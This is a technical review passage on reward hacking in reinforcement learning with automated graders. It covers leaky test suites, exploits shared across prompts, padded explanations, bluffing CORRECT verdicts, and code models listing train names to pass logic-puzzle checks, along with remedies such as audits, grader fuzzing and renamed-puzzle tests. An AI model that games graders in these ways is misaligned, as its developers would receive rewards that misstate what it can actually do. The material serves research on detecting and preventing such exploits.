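Errors in real test suites are persistent, since a wrong program that passes the tests once will pass them every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how such errors affect training and preregistered the main analyses, fixing the predictions and tests before collecting the data. Two sets of runs trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps, with five random seeds each. One set used the original tests for rewards, about three per task, and the other used a separate suite of about 105 automatically generated tests per task.

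On 292 other tasks, the models trained with the larger suite scored 0.20 points higher than those trained with the weaker tests, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided in advance to count a loss of less than 1.5 points as small. The models trained with the weaker tests collected 8.37 points more reward in training, but their ability neither improved nor noticeably declined as a result. About 15% of the responses that earned a reward failed the larger suite, and this share was almost the same in the last quarter of training as in the first.

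The base model largely determined where the false positives appeared. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 of its responses to each task and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. This count correlated strongly (0.80) with the task's false positives during training. On the tasks that this audit flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded responses were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. On 9 of 11 tasks with especially persistent errors, the untrained models' false positives gave the typical wrong output at least as often as the trained models' did.

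Zhang checked all 2,821 false positives from the main experiment and judged 47.6% of the programs to be actually wrong. Most of the others had been flagged for a different reason, such as a generated test that rejected correct code. The 47.6% estimate started at 68.8% and fell as the rules for excluding such cases became stricter.

Because 400 steps may be too short, Zhang preregistered 12 runs of 800 steps with two other small models. The share of false positives did not grow in any of them. The test was weak for one of the models, a Llama with about a billion parameters, and would have missed a rise of about four points roughly 63% of the time. The result also applies only to small models and short programs, but within those limits it is good evidence that persistent errors need not grow.

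### Why theory predicts inheritance

A policy might inherit false positives from its base model without making them more common relative to right answers. Many training objectives include a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the base model. A standard result is that the best policy under such an objective multiplies the base model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), where r is the reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the base model gives the right answer 40% of the time, a wrong answer that the grader accepts 5% of the time, and rejected answers 55% of the time. With β = 0.25 and rewards of 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones, the factors are about 55 and 1. The probabilities become 87%, 11% and 2%. The right answer is eight times as likely as the accepted wrong one both before and after training.

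Training of this kind filters out rejected responses and leaves the mixture of accepted ones unchanged. Li and colleagues use this as their null hypothesis, and they note that a common way of measuring exploits can make it look false. Suppose the policy passes 80% of the time on one prompt, always honestly, and 10% of the time on another, where half of the passes are exploits. Exploits make up 5.6% of all accepted responses. If the policy learns to pass every time on both prompts, with the same mixture on each, exploits rise to 25%, only because the second prompt now supplies half of the accepted responses. Li and colleagues therefore calculate the share of accepted responses that are wrong separately for each prompt and average the results. They call this the hack fraction, and this report calls it the exploit share.

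### The same wrong answer on 64 multiplication problems

Unlike the filter, real training often has little or no penalty for moving away from the base model, and it takes small steps on one set of parameters that produces the responses to every prompt. Li and colleagues tested the effect of sharing parameters across prompts by training a transformer with 101,706 parameters on their 64 multiplication problems. Because there were only 100 possible two-digit answers, they could calculate the exact probability of each one at every step instead of estimating it from samples.

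For each of the 64 problems, the grader accepted the right answer and one wrong answer that was not the right answer to any other problem. The false-positive rate was therefore the same in every condition. Universality ranged from u = 1/64, where each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, to u = 1, where all 64 problems shared one.

Li and colleagues planted the exploits in the base model by making them 3% of its supervised training target. The base model gave the right answer with an average probability of 0.441 and had an exploit share of 0.128. They ran reinforcement learning for 400 steps with ten seeds and several learning rates. They then picked the smallest learning rate that earned close to the highest reward, as a developer who couldn't see the true accuracy might.

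The final exploit share was 0.025 when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer and 0.160 when all the problems shared one. Training therefore reduced the instance-specific exploits to well below the base model's 0.128. Accuracy was 0.974 in the first case and 0.840 in the second. In an experiment that varied both universality and the grader's false-positive rate over an eightfold range, universality explained 43% of the variance in a related measure of exploitation, and the false-positive rate explained 12%.

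The evidence that training amplified the universal exploit is weak at this learning rate. The final exploit share ranged from 0.02 to 0.56 across the ten seeds, with a median of 0.11, below the base model's share. Amplification is clear only in some of the other set-ups. The table gives the average change in the exploit share from the base model.

| Training method and learning rate | Accepted on 1 problem (u = 1/64) | Accepted on all 64 (u = 1) |
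|---|---|---|
| Adam, 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| Adam, 0.001 (the main result) | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| Adam, 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| Adam, 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| Sampled GRPO, 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 |
| Plain gradient descent, 0.3 | −0.077 | +0.867 |

In every row, the universal exploit ended up higher than the instance-specific ones. Whether training raised or lowered an exploit relative to the base model depended on the learning rate. Adam, the usual optimiser for neural networks, adjusts each parameter's step size. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, even the instance-specific exploits grew, and accuracy fell to 0.275.

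As a control, Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of the same base transformer on each problem, so an update for one problem could not affect another. With one shared model, the exploit share rose by an average of 0.021 each time the number of problems sharing the wrong answer doubled. With separate copies, it rose by 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. Under the universal exploit, the copies' exploit share fell by 0.090 and their accuracy reached 0.959. Since the architecture and starting point were the same, this is strong evidence that sharing parameters across prompts causes the effect of universality in this setting.

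### Why a shared answer rises or falls

The baseline in the reward determines the direction of the effect. Suppose the policy has the same pass rate V on every prompt and writes a particular wrong answer with the same small probability on each.

1. On a prompt that accepts the wrong answer, its advantage is 1 − V, so training pushes it up in proportion to 1 − V.
2. On a prompt that rejects it, its advantage is −V, so training pushes it down in proportion to V.
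3. Because the prompts share parameters, each push also changes the probability of the same answer on the other prompts. If the pushes carry over equally well between all prompts, they simply add up.
4. A fraction u of the prompts push up and 1 − u push down, so the total is proportional to u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V, which simplifies to u − V.

Training pushes up a shared wrong answer when its universality, the share of prompts on which the grader accepts it, exceeds the pass rate. If the grader accepts an answer on 80% of prompts and the pass rate is 0.45, the upward pushes total 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44 and the downward ones 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09, for a net push of +0.35. At a pass rate of 0.9, the totals are 0.08 and 0.18, and the net push is −0.10. Training can therefore amplify the same error early on and suppress it later, when the policy passes more often. Training never pushes down an answer that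 the grader accepts on every prompt. Right answers gain little this way because most of them differ from prompt to prompt.

If each prompt has its own copy of the model, only training on that prompt affects its answers. In the simplest case, the threshold is then the same as in Moya and colleagues' three-response example, where the wrong answer that the grader accepts gains on the right one only if it is already more probable.

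Training on a prompt makes an answer more or less likely in proportion to how often the policy writes it there. When that frequency differs between prompts, the rule has to measure universality as a weighted fraction, the share of the policy's total probability of writing the answer that falls on prompts that accept it. (The full version also weights each prompt by how strongly its updates carry over.) In the main experiment, the base model had learned to write each planted answer mostly on the problems that accepted it. When a quarter of the problems shared an answer, 68% of its probability fell on them. The initial pass rate was 0.475, so the plain rule predicts that training will at first make this answer less likely, while the weighted rule predicts the opposite. This helps explain why exploits in the GRPO runs began to grow at an unweighted universality of only about 0.27.

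Li and colleagues checked this explanation with a base model that had learned to write one wrong answer about equally often on all 64 problems. They started every condition from this model and changed only the problems on which the grader accepted that answer. Training suppressed the answer in every condition except the one where the grader accepted it on all 64 problems. Even when the grader accepted it on half of them, the rejections on the other half were enough to suppress it.

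The rule is approximate even in this small model. Li and colleagues compared it with the exact effect of other prompts on the gap between the exploit and the right answer. The weighted version predicted the direction of this effect correctly at 93% of points when they averaged over prompts, but for only 70% of individual prompts. The plain version, u − V, was right for 71% and 53%, respectively, so for a single prompt it was barely better than chance. Effects between different answers, which the rule leaves out, were about as large as the effect it describes.

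### The classifier's threshold of one half

The arithmetic of Li and colleagues' rule is similar to that of the vote among a classifier's training examples, though they do not make the comparison. Agreeing and disagreeing examples count equally at first in the classifier's vote, so the threshold is one half. For a policy, an accepting prompt has weight 1 − V and a rejecting prompt has weight V. These weights are equal only when the pass rate V is 0.5, where the policy's threshold is also one half.

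If the analogy holds, weak policies should be easier to mislead than classifiers, and strong ones harder. A policy that passes 10% of the time could learn an answer that the grader accepts on 15% of prompts, whereas a classifier would not favor a cue that agreed with only 15% of its examples. At a pass rate of 90%, training makes an answer accepted on 80% of prompts less likely, whereas a classifier would initially clearly favor a cue that agreed with 80% of its examples.

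Training pressure against an exploit can also fade, whereas the exceptions to a shortcut stay in a fixed dataset. A prompt where the grader rejects a wrong answer trains the policy against that answer only while the policy still writes it there. If the policy learns on which prompts the grader accepts the answer and writes it only on those, the pressure disappears. This follows from the formula, but nobody has tested it on a full-size language model.

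### Two repairs that look equally good

Universality also affects which repair to a grader is worth making. Li and colleagues trained a base model on 64 problems, each with two exploits, a wrong answer shared by all the problems and one specific to that problem. They then repaired the grader either by rejecting the shared answer everywhere or by rejecting all the specific ones. Each repair removed 64 false positives, one per problem, so an audit that counts errors would rate the two repairs equally.

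At a learning rate of 0.001, the policy's accuracy was 0.987 after the first repair and 0.909 after the second. At 0.003, where training strongly amplifies the shared answer, accuracy was 38 points higher after the first repair, which did better in nine of the ten seeds. The policies earned at least 0.973 of the maximum reward under both repairs, so the reward did not reveal the gap in accuracy.

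Parameter sharing explains only part of this. A control policy with separate parameters for each problem also did 6 points better after the first repair, presumably because the base model wrote the shared answer more often than the specific ones. That leaves about 2 points for sharing to explain at the lower learning rate, which could be chance, and 32 points at the higher rate.

### How much the small model can settle

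Li and colleagues suggest that universality could reconcile the conflicting studies. Each wrong program in Zhang's experiment passes the tests for one task, whereas a policy that rewrites the test file in Countdown can do so on every puzzle. The hypothesis is plausible, but nobody has measured how universal the errors are in either study. Zhang's results also fit it imperfectly. The false positives stayed at about the same share of the rewarded responses, while the instance-specific exploits in the multiplication task declined. In Zhang's largest group of similar errors, all 55 of the genuinely wrong programs were different, so it is unclear what would even count as "the same wrong answer" there.

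The multiplication experiment has other limits. The policy did not have to discover any of the planted exploits. Each answer is only two digits, and a shared error has to be the same string, whereas a language model can make the same kind of mistake in many different words. The experiment comes from a workshop paper and uses one very small network, and whether training amplifies or suppresses an exploit there depends on the learning rate. Exploits that work on more prompts fared better than exploits that work on fewer at nearly all the settings tested, so that result is better supported.

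Universality alone also doesn't predict the outcome for a real language model. Egashira and colleagues rewarded universal phrases, and one ruined training while another hardly affected it.

### Padding an explanation

Two other studies from 2026 examined errors that reward a general habit instead of one fixed string. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter models to explain the decisions of access-control rules, which allow or block an action according to ten features such as the user's role. Only 124,416 situations are possible, so a program can work out exactly which features each decision depended on. An explanation's true score combines how many of the features it cites matter and how many of the features that matter it cites.

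The researchers trained the same model for 150 steps against several deliberately faulty graders and calculated the true score throughout. Before training, they also tested each grader on pairs of explanations to see how often it preferred the worse one. The starting model's true score was 0.731.

| Grader | Prefers the worse explanation | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.838 and 0.905 |
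| Checks that the cited features are enough to fix the decision | 20.8% | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Checks only that the explanation cites the features that matter | 13.2% | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision | 50.4% | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 4.3% | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 14.3% | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Cannot tell some related features apart | 3.0% | 0.844 and 0.806 |

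(Where there are two scores, they come from two seeds.)

The grader that checks for sufficiency can be exploited in every situation, because a list of all ten features is always enough to determine the decision. The policies moved towards this exploit, and by the end of training they cited about eight features. In one printed case, a policy cited eight when only three mattered. The grader's reward reached 0.940 in one of these runs while the true score fell. Training with the third grader in the table, which also has no penalty for irrelevant features, produced the same padding.

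Random misreadings lowered the true score as much as padding did. With a 15% chance of misreading each feature, a grader misreads something in about 80% of explanations, a much higher error rate than Plesner and colleagues' 15% of groups. The noisy graders scored the policies too low, so a developer would at least see that something was wrong, whereas the padded explanations got nearly full marks.

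The grader that checks only the decision ranked explanations no better than chance, but it did less harm than the graders that rewarded padding. Nearly every response had the right decision, so all the responses in a group usually got the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps changed nothing. A grader with one of its access rules missing got up to 10% of all decisions wrong but did no measurable harm, because it still ranked explanations almost correctly. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that two properties of a grader predict the outcome: how often it ranks the worse response higher, and whether it overrates or underrates responses on average. They found more damage per ranking error when a grader overrated responses.

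The pattern is better established than its size. The sufficiency grader did harm in all ten further runs with different models and software, and in seven the harm exceeded two standard errors. But the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with about 0.218 in the original experiment, and several attempts to explain the difference failed.

### Bluffing when one answer always pays

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study an error that extra tests can't fully remove. A model has to judge whether a Python function is correct. It can answer BUGGY and give an input on which the function fails, which a checker can confirm, or it can answer CORRECT, which tests can never prove. If the reward gives b for CORRECT without a check and r for a confirmed counterexample, a model can bluff by answering CORRECT on a buggy program and will always receive b.

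If the model finds a valid counterexample a fraction p of the time and receives reward r for it, an honest attempt earns pr on average, and a bluff earns b. A simple prediction is that the model stays honest during training if pr/b is greater than 1. A 3-billion-parameter coding model had p = 0.735, so with b = 1, r would have to exceed about 1.36. The researchers tested the prediction on code, logic puzzles and arithmetic problems where "I don't know" was the safe answer. No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, defined as giving the honest verdict at most 20% of the time.

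At ratios below 1, some runs recovered because the model improved. To separate this effect from the size of the reward, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at a rate equal to the starting model's success rate. Both gave honest verdicts the same expected reward at the start, but only the checker's reward rose as the model improved. On the logic puzzles, with a ratio of 0.95, all four checker runs recovered to between 68% and 85% honest, while all four lottery runs collapsed. The bluff was equally available in both cases, so whether training amplified it depended on how quickly the reward for honest verdicts rose.

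Training is also affected by prompts on which the bluff is the right answer. Rewarding the model for calling correct programs CORRECT makes it more likely to say the same of buggy ones, because the parameters are shared. Bottman and Oblomkov represent this effect with a term κ. A training step increases honesty only if the weighted success rate multiplied by r/b exceeds 1 + κ, where the weighting favours programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. On code, the initial threshold was a ratio of about 2.1 instead of 1. At a ratio of 1.25, the coder recognised only 26% of buggy programs after ten steps. When the researchers removed the correct programs from training, it recognised 92%, but by step 30 it was calling every correct program buggy.

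The multiplication experiment could not show this effect because its planted answers were wrong on every problem. For real graders, an audit of universality should therefore also count the prompts on which an accepted response is correct, since those prompts reinforce the response just as false positives do.

Raising the reward for counterexamples does not fully solve the problem, because it also pushes models to call correct programs buggy. At a reward ratio of 3, two code models recognised most of the buggy programs, but after 100 steps the share of correct programs they called correct had fallen from 80% to 45% in one and from 74% to 52% in the other. Each figure comes from one run.

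The collapsed models could still tell the two cases apart. A linear classifier fitted to the base model's internal activity on the logic puzzles separated the cases well in all ten collapsed models it was tried on. The order of training mattered too. At r/b = 1.39, models trained from the start on the harder logic puzzles ended up 20% to 47% honest, while models first rewarded only for valid proofs and refutations ended up 78% to 82% honest.

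## 2020 to 2026: which remedies for shortcuts carry over to reward exploits

Nearly every remedy for a shortcut needs data in which the accidental cue fails. McCoy and colleagues wrote sentences in which word overlap gave the wrong answer, and Zech and colleagues tested their networks on X-rays from a third hospital. A universal exploit, however, still works on new prompts as long as the same grader marks the responses. A remedy therefore carries over to reward exploits only if it adds information about correctness that the grader's verdicts do not contain.

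### What the training record cannot show

Testing a policy on held-out prompts does not reveal an exploit if the same grader marks the replies, just as test data from the same source as the training data does not reveal a shortcut. After Zhao and colleagues' policy had collapsed, the judge still accepted most of its replies to held-out questions.

The rest of the training record does not help either, because it looks the same whether or not some accepted responses are wrong. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two copies of a training run that make the same random choices. In one copy, every response that the grader accepts is right, and in the other some are wrong. Both copies start with the same model, so they sample the same first response, get the same reward and make the same update. This repeats at every later step, because correctness affects nothing that the system computes.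 A monitor that reads only the record therefore raises an alarm in both copies or in neither, so its detection rate equals its false alarm rate.

Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong does not solve the problem. Suppose the grader accepts both "12" and "15" as answers to a question, and nothing in the record shows which is right. An update that makes "15" rarer reduces errors if the answer is 12 but reduces right answers if it is 15. Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only the record can guarantee to reduce the errors without also reducing the right answers. The result also covers penalties that restrict how the policy changes. In an artificial setting, they added one such penalty and evaluated the same runs under two opposite assumptions about which accepted responses were right. The penalty had the intended effect under one assumption and the opposite effect under the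 other, and changing its strength only changed which assumption it worked under.

### Audits of accepted responses

Developers can get the missing information from audits, in which a person or a slower, more careful program checks whether an accepted response is correct. If 5% of accepted responses are exploits, 60 random audits have a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% are, the same chance requires about 3,000 audits, so a few audits will usually miss an exploit in its early stages.

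Moya and colleagues also use audits to correct the training itself. An audited error shows which change to the parameters would make that error less likely. But the policy uses the same parameters for its right answers, so this change could make those less likely too. Their method, projected audit correction, first removes the part of the change that would affect the pass rate. If g is the gradient of the pass rate and p_H is the probability of the audited errors, the correction is

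−λ [∇p_H − ((g · ∇p_H)/‖g‖²) g]

where λ sets its strength. If the grader never rejects a right answer, the pass rate is the probability of a right answer plus the probability of an accepted error. The correction leaves this sum unchanged, so when it lowers the probability of errors by one point, it raises the probability of right answers by one point.

If the audits cover every error, the share of errors among accepted responses after time t is at most

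e^(−λκt) h₀ + D(1 − e^(−λκt))/(4λκ)

where h₀ is the share at the start, D is an upper limit on how hard the ordinary reward pushes towards errors, and κ measures how strongly the correction acts on the policy. With D = 0.4 and λκ = 2, for example, the limit settles at 5%. The guarantee assumes exact gradients, and κ has to stay above zero throughout training.

Ordinary training on the digit-replacement task had left only 2.2% of answers correct. With the correction, the model got 97.2% right when audits covered every accepted response and 95.2% when they covered a random quarter. The second result is more useful, because auditing everything amounts to having a perfect grader.

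Auditing a quarter was probably enough because the errors were so alike. The natural mistake was to copy the hint in the prompt, so an audit on one prompt also helped reduce copying on others. Sharing parameters across prompts made universal exploits grow in Li and colleagues' experiment, but it should also make them easier to remove. Auditing an error that works on only one prompt would help much less. The audits in this experiment were also free of mistakes, and the model was very small and had started with examples that were 30% correct. In a separate test on artificial data, where the researchers fixed the set of audited responses in advance, auditing only a small fraction left the final error probability high.

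### Replies that ignore the prompt

Developers can run the equivalent of a partial-input baseline on a grader by submitting a reply that ignores the prompt and measuring how often it passes. Zhao and colleagues did this with ten empty replies after their policy had collapsed, but the test needs no policy, so developers can run it before training starts. By Li and colleagues' approximate rule, a reply is dangerous if its universality exceeds the policy's current pass rate.

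This test is easier to interpret than a hypothesis-only baseline, because accepting a blank space as a solution is a grading error whatever the policy does later. The test does not show whether the policy will write a blank space often enough for training to reinforce it. As with a baseline, a clean result is inconclusive, because a grader may reject every reply on the tester's list and still have a fault that the list does not cover.

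Ray extends the test to responses that are wrong in more specific ways. He uses fuzzing, a software testing method that feeds a program many odd inputs to find those it mishandles. He starts from tasks with known answers, generates several kinds of wrong responses, and gives each one to both the grader under test and a stricter reference grader. A response that the first accepts and the second rejects is a possible exploit, and its type suggests what to fix.

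Ray tried this on three graders that he had deliberately written with common bugs. One checked mathematics answers, one checked commands for software tools, and one checked short Python functions. He then added checks one at a time and counted the wrong responses that still passed:

| Grader | Wrong responses accepted at first | After each added check |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 100 of 120 | require a marked final answer: 28; reject contradictory answers: 28; allow less numerical error: 0 |
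| Tool commands | 437 of 500 | check the tool's name: 374; check the values: 187; reject extra fields: 124; reject duplicate fields: 62; require one exact command: 0 |
| Python functions | 55 of 100 | ignore printed text: 26; add hidden tests: 0 |

The sizes of these reductions are weak evidence about real training because they depend on the mixture of wrong responses. Ray lists eight ways of spoiling a tool command, and 500 divided by eight is 62.5. The count falls by about 62, or by three times that, at every step, which is what would happen if the eight kinds were equally common and each check removed one or three of them. A policy would not produce the eight kinds in equal numbers, so the method is better for finding faults than for ranking them.

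The bugs also differ in how useful they would be to a policy. The mathematics grader accepted many wrong responses because the right number appeared somewhere before the final answer, so a policy would have to find that number first. The bug in the first version of the tool grader is much closer to a universal exploit, because the grader checked only that the required fields were present and a policy could pass every task by filling them with anything.

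A grader can also do well in such a test by rejecting too much. The main tests for tool commands and Python functions contained no correct responses, so a grader that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. In a smaller test with 20 Python programs, the strict grader accepted all four correct ones and rejected all 16 wrong ones, while the buggy one accepted all 20. Ray also ran 80 wrong tool commands through jsonschema, an existing program for checking structured data. Jsonschema rejected them all, but only because it could not read any of them, so the result does not show that it would catch a readable command with wrong values.

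His test of math-verify, an open-source checker for mathematics answers, was more informative. It accepted all 40 right responses and 10 of 60 wrong ones. All ten had the right value in the text but no marked final answer. Whether these are errors depends on whether the designers want to require the mark, as Ray's stricter rule does and math-verify doesn't. A stricter checker accepted the same 40 right responses and none of the wrong ones.

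Fuzzing can imitate some of a policy's exploration. When Ray kept the wrong responses that had passed the buggy grader and generated variations of them, every response in the next round exploited it. But his variations came from fixed templates and he trained no language model, so fuzzing could miss exploits that a real policy would find. Running a sample of the policy's own responses through both graders would catch some of these.

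### Renaming the trains in a logic puzzle

HANS and the edited horse pictures exposed shortcuts by changing the input so that the cue no longer went with the right answer. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) adapted this idea to reward exploits. Its method, isomorphic perturbation testing, keeps the prompt and response the same and changes the facts the grader uses to check the response.

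The tasks are the logic puzzles mentioned in Gupta and Joshi's review. The model reads facts about some trains and their cars, including which trains go east and which go west, and has to write a rule that picks out the eastbound ones. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west, so a good rule is that a train goes east if it has a red car. Because the same rule can be written in many ways, the ordinary grader runs it as a small logic program and checks that it labels every train correctly. A program that only states that train0 goes east also passes.

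The altered check renames every train and car (train0 might become t1) but leaves properties such as "red" unchanged. The red-car rule still works because the renamed puzzle has the same structure. The statement about train0 fails because no train has that name anymore. Helff and colleagues classify a response as a shortcut if it passes the ordinary check and fails the renamed one. The test needs only the response, so it works on commercial models whose internals are not public.

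Each model received 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty. The table gives results for some of the models. Levels 11 to 20 are the harder half of the puzzles.

| Model | Really solved, hardest quarter | Shortcuts, easier 500 puzzles | Shortcuts, harder 500 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 1 | 82 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 0 | 32 |
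| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 37 | 331 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 2% | 3 | 10 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 7% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

None of the models that Helff and colleagues classify as trained without RLVR listed the trains, even though most of them solved very few of the hard puzzles. The researchers conclude that the exploit is specific to models trained with RLVR. This comparison alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and the models compared differ in many other ways. RLVR is also not sufficient to produce the exploit. OLMo 3 32B had it and never listed the trains, while OLMo 3.1, which had the same set-up but more RLVR, did so 13 times. GPT-5 nano produced nearly three quarters of all the shortcuts in the study, so it dominates the overall trend with difficulty. The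 rise in shortcuts with reasoning effort is more convincing, because it occurs within one model.

Some responses worded the list to look like a rule, saying that a train goes east if it has this car, or that car, and so on, naming each car individually. The researchers see this as a possible sign of pressure to conceal the exploit. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for a rule, so a response that looks like one is closer to what the model would normally write.

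A controlled experiment provides the best evidence on cause. It compared two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, each trained for about 500 steps, that differed only in whether the reward was the ordinary check or the renamed one. With the ordinary check as the reward, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept climbing while the renamed score levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a scale with a maximum of 10. With the renamed check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero. There was only one run of each kind.

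This remedy carries over better than most because the altered check can replace the faulty one during training. A classifier's developers have to add enough altered examples to outweigh the cue, whereas renaming the trains makes a rule that only lists them by name fail on every puzzle. It works because the developers know that a good rule cannot depend on names, which the ordinary grader does not test. But they need to find a suitable change for each kind of task, and the change exposes only exploits that depend on what it alters. For example, a rule that described each eastbound train in full by the colours and lengths of its cars would usually still pass after the renaming, although it explains no more than a list of names does.

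For a grader with an answer key, the obvious change is to replace the right answer in the key with a wrong one and see whether the response still passes. This would expose a response that passes because it contains "python". It might miss an empty reply that passes because the judge solves the question itself. The judge would find that the wrong answer disagrees with its own solution and output NO, which would look like normal behaviour.

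### Training on groups where the cue fails

Other remedies change how the classifier trains. The most direct is group reweighting. Developers group the training examples by both label and cue, such as waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on water, and landbirds on land, and count examples from the small groups more heavily. In the two-feature task, the average push on the artifact's weight at the first step was 4.5. If the examples where the artifact agrees with the label and those where it disagrees count equally in total, the push is 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 0, and the first step changes only the true feature's weight.

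*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) describes group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, instead of the average over all examples. Developers need to know the cue in advance to define the groups. Even then, a large network can undo the benefit by memorising the exceptions to the cue. Once it fits every training example, the loss is almost zero in every group, so there is no worst group left to improve. Group DRO then did no better than ordinary training on the worst group in new data. It helped only when combined with stronger regularisation, which stops the network from fitting every example.

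Researchers usually judge these methods by worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) compared several methods on photographs of birds against land or water backgrounds and on the celebrity faces in CelebA. Ordinary training had the best average accuracy but the lowest worst-group accuracy.

Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses data from several sources, called environments, instead of groups defined by a known cue. It looks for features on which the same classifier is the best possible in every environment. In Pezeshki and colleagues' coloured digits, for example, colour matches the label 80% of the time in one part of the training set and 90% in the other, so a classifier that relies on colour would need a different confidence level in each.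 Shape predicts the label 75% of the time in both, so a classifier that relies on shape can use the same confidence level throughout. The method therefore selects shape, although colour is the better predictor in both parts. If colour had matched 90% of the time in both, the method would have had no basis for rejecting it.

Last-layer retraining takes less compute. Developers train a network normally, freeze everything except its final linear layer, and refit that layer on a small set in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson reported in 2022 that this could match more elaborate methods on the usual benchmarks. The network had often learned the intended features as well as the shortcut, but the final layer gave too much weight to the shortcut.

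The gains from special training methods are less certain when developers do not know the cue. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), compared under the same conditions many methods for handling data from new sources, and found that carefully tuned ordinary training generally matched them. This is consistent with the results on birds and faces, where developers could label the groups and choose the model with the best worst-group accuracy. Ordinary training remains a standard baseline, as in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), which tests its method on images and text.

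All these methods need groups or environments in which the cue behaves differently, but a universal exploit works the same way in all of them. Suppose a policy that does the task passes 70% of algebra prompts and 40% of geometry prompts, and a policy that writes "python" passes all of both. Maximising the reward of the worst group selects the second policy, because its worst group scores 100%. Searching for behaviour that works equally well in every environment also selects it.

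Reweighting the prompts does not help with a universal exploit either, because no prompt trains the model to use the exploit less, whatever weight it is given.

Reweighting prompts could help with an exploit that works on only some of them. By Li and colleagues' approximation, if the policy's pass rate is 45%, training makes a shared wrong answer more likely when the grader accepts it on 80% of prompts. If the 20% of prompts where the grader rejects it counted six times as much, the other prompts would supply 0.8/(0.8 + 1.2) = 40% of the total weight. That is below the pass rate, so training would make the answer less likely. Developers could find the prompts to upweight by running the answer through the grader on all of them. This is only arithmetic and would need testing on a language model, where reweighting would also affect what else the policy learns.

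### Repairing a learned grader

These methods apply more directly when the grader is itself a model trained on labelled data, because people's labels include cases where the cue predicts the wrong answer. In Singhal and colleagues' preference data, the longer response won only slightly more often than the shorter one, so there were many exceptions. But defining groups requires labels for every cue, and Ye and colleagues note that preference data rarely have them. Their method, PRISM, computes the cues instead. It uses simple rules to measure each response's length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o to rate qualities such as how much the response flatters the user.

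PRISM trains the reward model on pairs of responses with the loss

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − λ₁K) + λ₂R

where K is near 1 if the two responses are similar in the measured cues and near 0 if they are very different. Subtracting λ₁K makes the model work harder on similar pairs, where length or flattery cannot explain the preference. R adds up the squared correlations between the reward and each cue within a batch. Since λ₁ never rises above 0.1, the first change is small. For a pair that the model currently scores equally, it strengthens the update by at most 5%.

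On RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads reward models, an ordinary model's rewards correlated strongly with length and more weakly with tone and flattery. PRISM's correlations with all three were close to zero. That shows the penalty worked, but not that the model had learned what people want. The measured cues also included helpfulness and creativity, which are hard to call artifacts, and removing a link between reward and helpfulness could do harm.

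*DynaCF* describes a method that removes surface features from the preferred response and measures how much the reward model's preference changes. For example, it deletes headings, filler or flattering phrases, and keeps the edited version only if enough of the original words remain. If s is the average change in the difference between the two rewards, plus a penalty when the preference reverses, the pair's weight in training is

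w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

Suppose the preferred response leads by 1.2 points with its headings and by 0.5 without them. Then s is 0.7 and the pair gets a weight of 0.3. Pairs where the plainer response won mostly keep their full weight, because a plain response has few surface features to remove, so the method acts like group reweighting without needing group labels.

When the researchers computed the weights only once, before training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored lower on RM-Bench than with ordinary training (66.4% against 69.0%). Recomputing them throughout training raised the score to 73.1% and required about 12% more computation. Which pairs encourage a shortcut depends on what the model currently relies on, so a fixed list of suspicious examples may be misleading.

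The overall scores understate how much of the problem remains. In the Hard pairs of RM-Bench, where guessing scores 50%, the worse answer looks more polished, so style conflicts with content much as word overlap conflicts with meaning in HANS.

| Reward model | RM-Bench, overall | RM-Bench, Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 46.6% |
| PRISM, Llama 3.1 8B | 71.0% | 46.9% |
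| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 69.0% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 73.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 72.2% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 74.2% | 54.4% |

PRISM had the best overall score of the models that Ye and colleagues compared, but it did slightly worse than guessing on the Hard pairs, where another Llama 3.1 model scored 53.0%. The models were also trained on different data, which could explain PRISM's small overall lead. The DynaCF comparison is better controlled because each pair of models shared a starting model and a dataset. DynaCF did improve the models, but they still do only about as well as guessing when style is misleading.

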